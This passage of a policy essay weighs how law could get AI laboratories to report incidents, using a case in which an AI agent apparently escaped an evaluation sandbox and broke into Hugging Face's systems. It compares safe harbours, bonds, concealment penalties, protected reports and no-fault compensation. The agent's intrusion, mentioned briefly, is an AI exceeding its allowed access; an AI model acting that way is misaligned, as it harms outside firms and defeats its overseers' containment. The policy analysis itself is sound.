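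The fear of a shutdown has some basis. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. Anthropic's more cautious draft bill would let only the Department of Commerce seek to stop a model, and only with a federal judge's order and when the expected harm is catastrophic, so a laboratory could report an ordinary intrusion without risking a shutdown.

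FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, expects companies to show the same reluctance in Gold Eagle, a US programme for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities, if sharing creates liability or antitrust problems. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a safe harbour against liability from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and recover gradually if they took part in good faith. For example, if a laboratory paid $50 million and recovered $10 million a year, an authority could withhold a year's repayment because the laboratory had stopped reviewing its logs, without having to prove that it had hidden an incident.

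Critics reply that immunity can protect a negligent company from claims by the people it harmed. If the hospital-booking firm lost $6 million because a laboratory had ignored its own alerts, full immunity would leave the firm to bear that loss. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* criticises a Senate proposal on similar grounds, because the proposal would limit large technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law. Immunity could also make laboratories less careful, because they could avoid liability by reporting incidents promptly instead of building secure sandboxes.

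Accounts differ on whom the White House task force's proposed 12-month limit on liability would protect. Shorouk News describes it as a way to get AI companies to report incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, writes that it is for companies whose defences AI-driven attacks overwhelm. On Geller's account, Hugging Face would benefit and OpenAI would not. That version is easier to defend, because a company that an agent broke into did not create the danger.

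The strongest design probably combines leniency for those who report with a serious penalty for concealment. In his comparison with product recalls, Parker also wants both incentives to disclose and credible consequences for failing to. If the fine for an intrusion caused by poor containment is $10 million, and a laboratory that says nothing has a 20% chance of being caught, its expected fine for the intrusion is only $2 million.

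| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $10 million for the intrusion | $10 million | $2 million | Silence |
| Half the fine for those who report | $5 million | $2 million | Silence |
| An extra $30 million for concealment | $10 million | $8 million | Silence |
| Half the fine for reporting, and the extra $30 million | $5 million | $8 million | Reporting |

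Neither measure works alone with these numbers. A larger penalty for concealment could work without a discount, but a laboratory that had missed its deadline by a week would then have a stronger reason never to report.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A law can keep a report out of court without excusing what the report describes. CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, does this. Nobody can use a company's report to CISA as evidence in a lawsuit, or demand drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it. Agencies generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. The company's logs, emails and contracts do not get this protection.

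If a similar rule covered AI developers, OpenAI could tell an authority in confidence that staff had seen no need to stop an evaluation after an alert on 27 June. Hugging Face's lawyers could not use that report, but they could demand the alert and question the people who had read it. They would have to prove negligence themselves, but the rule would not prevent them from doing so.

The notice to the affected party needs different treatment from the protected report, because its recipient may have to show it to customers, insurers and a court. The developer could put the facts of the intrusion in the notice and its analysis of what went wrong in the report. A developer should lose the report's protection if it lied, destroyed logs, entered the system deliberately or failed to send the notice.

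Compensation could also come from outside the courts. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and schemes that pay victims without deciding who was at fault. Laboratories could finance such a scheme according to how many agents they run. The hospital-booking firm would recover its losses without proving negligence, so it would have less need for the laboratory to confess. But a laboratory would have little financial reason to improve its containment unless its contributions rose after each intrusion.

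Companies may still respond to any reporting duty by writing less down. Wei and Heim cite research by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues finding that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear the records will be used in a later lawsuit. A duty to preserve logs prevents this for machine records, since the law can list which ones a laboratory must keep. It is much harder to stop managers from telling engineers to discuss an alert by telephone instead of in writing.
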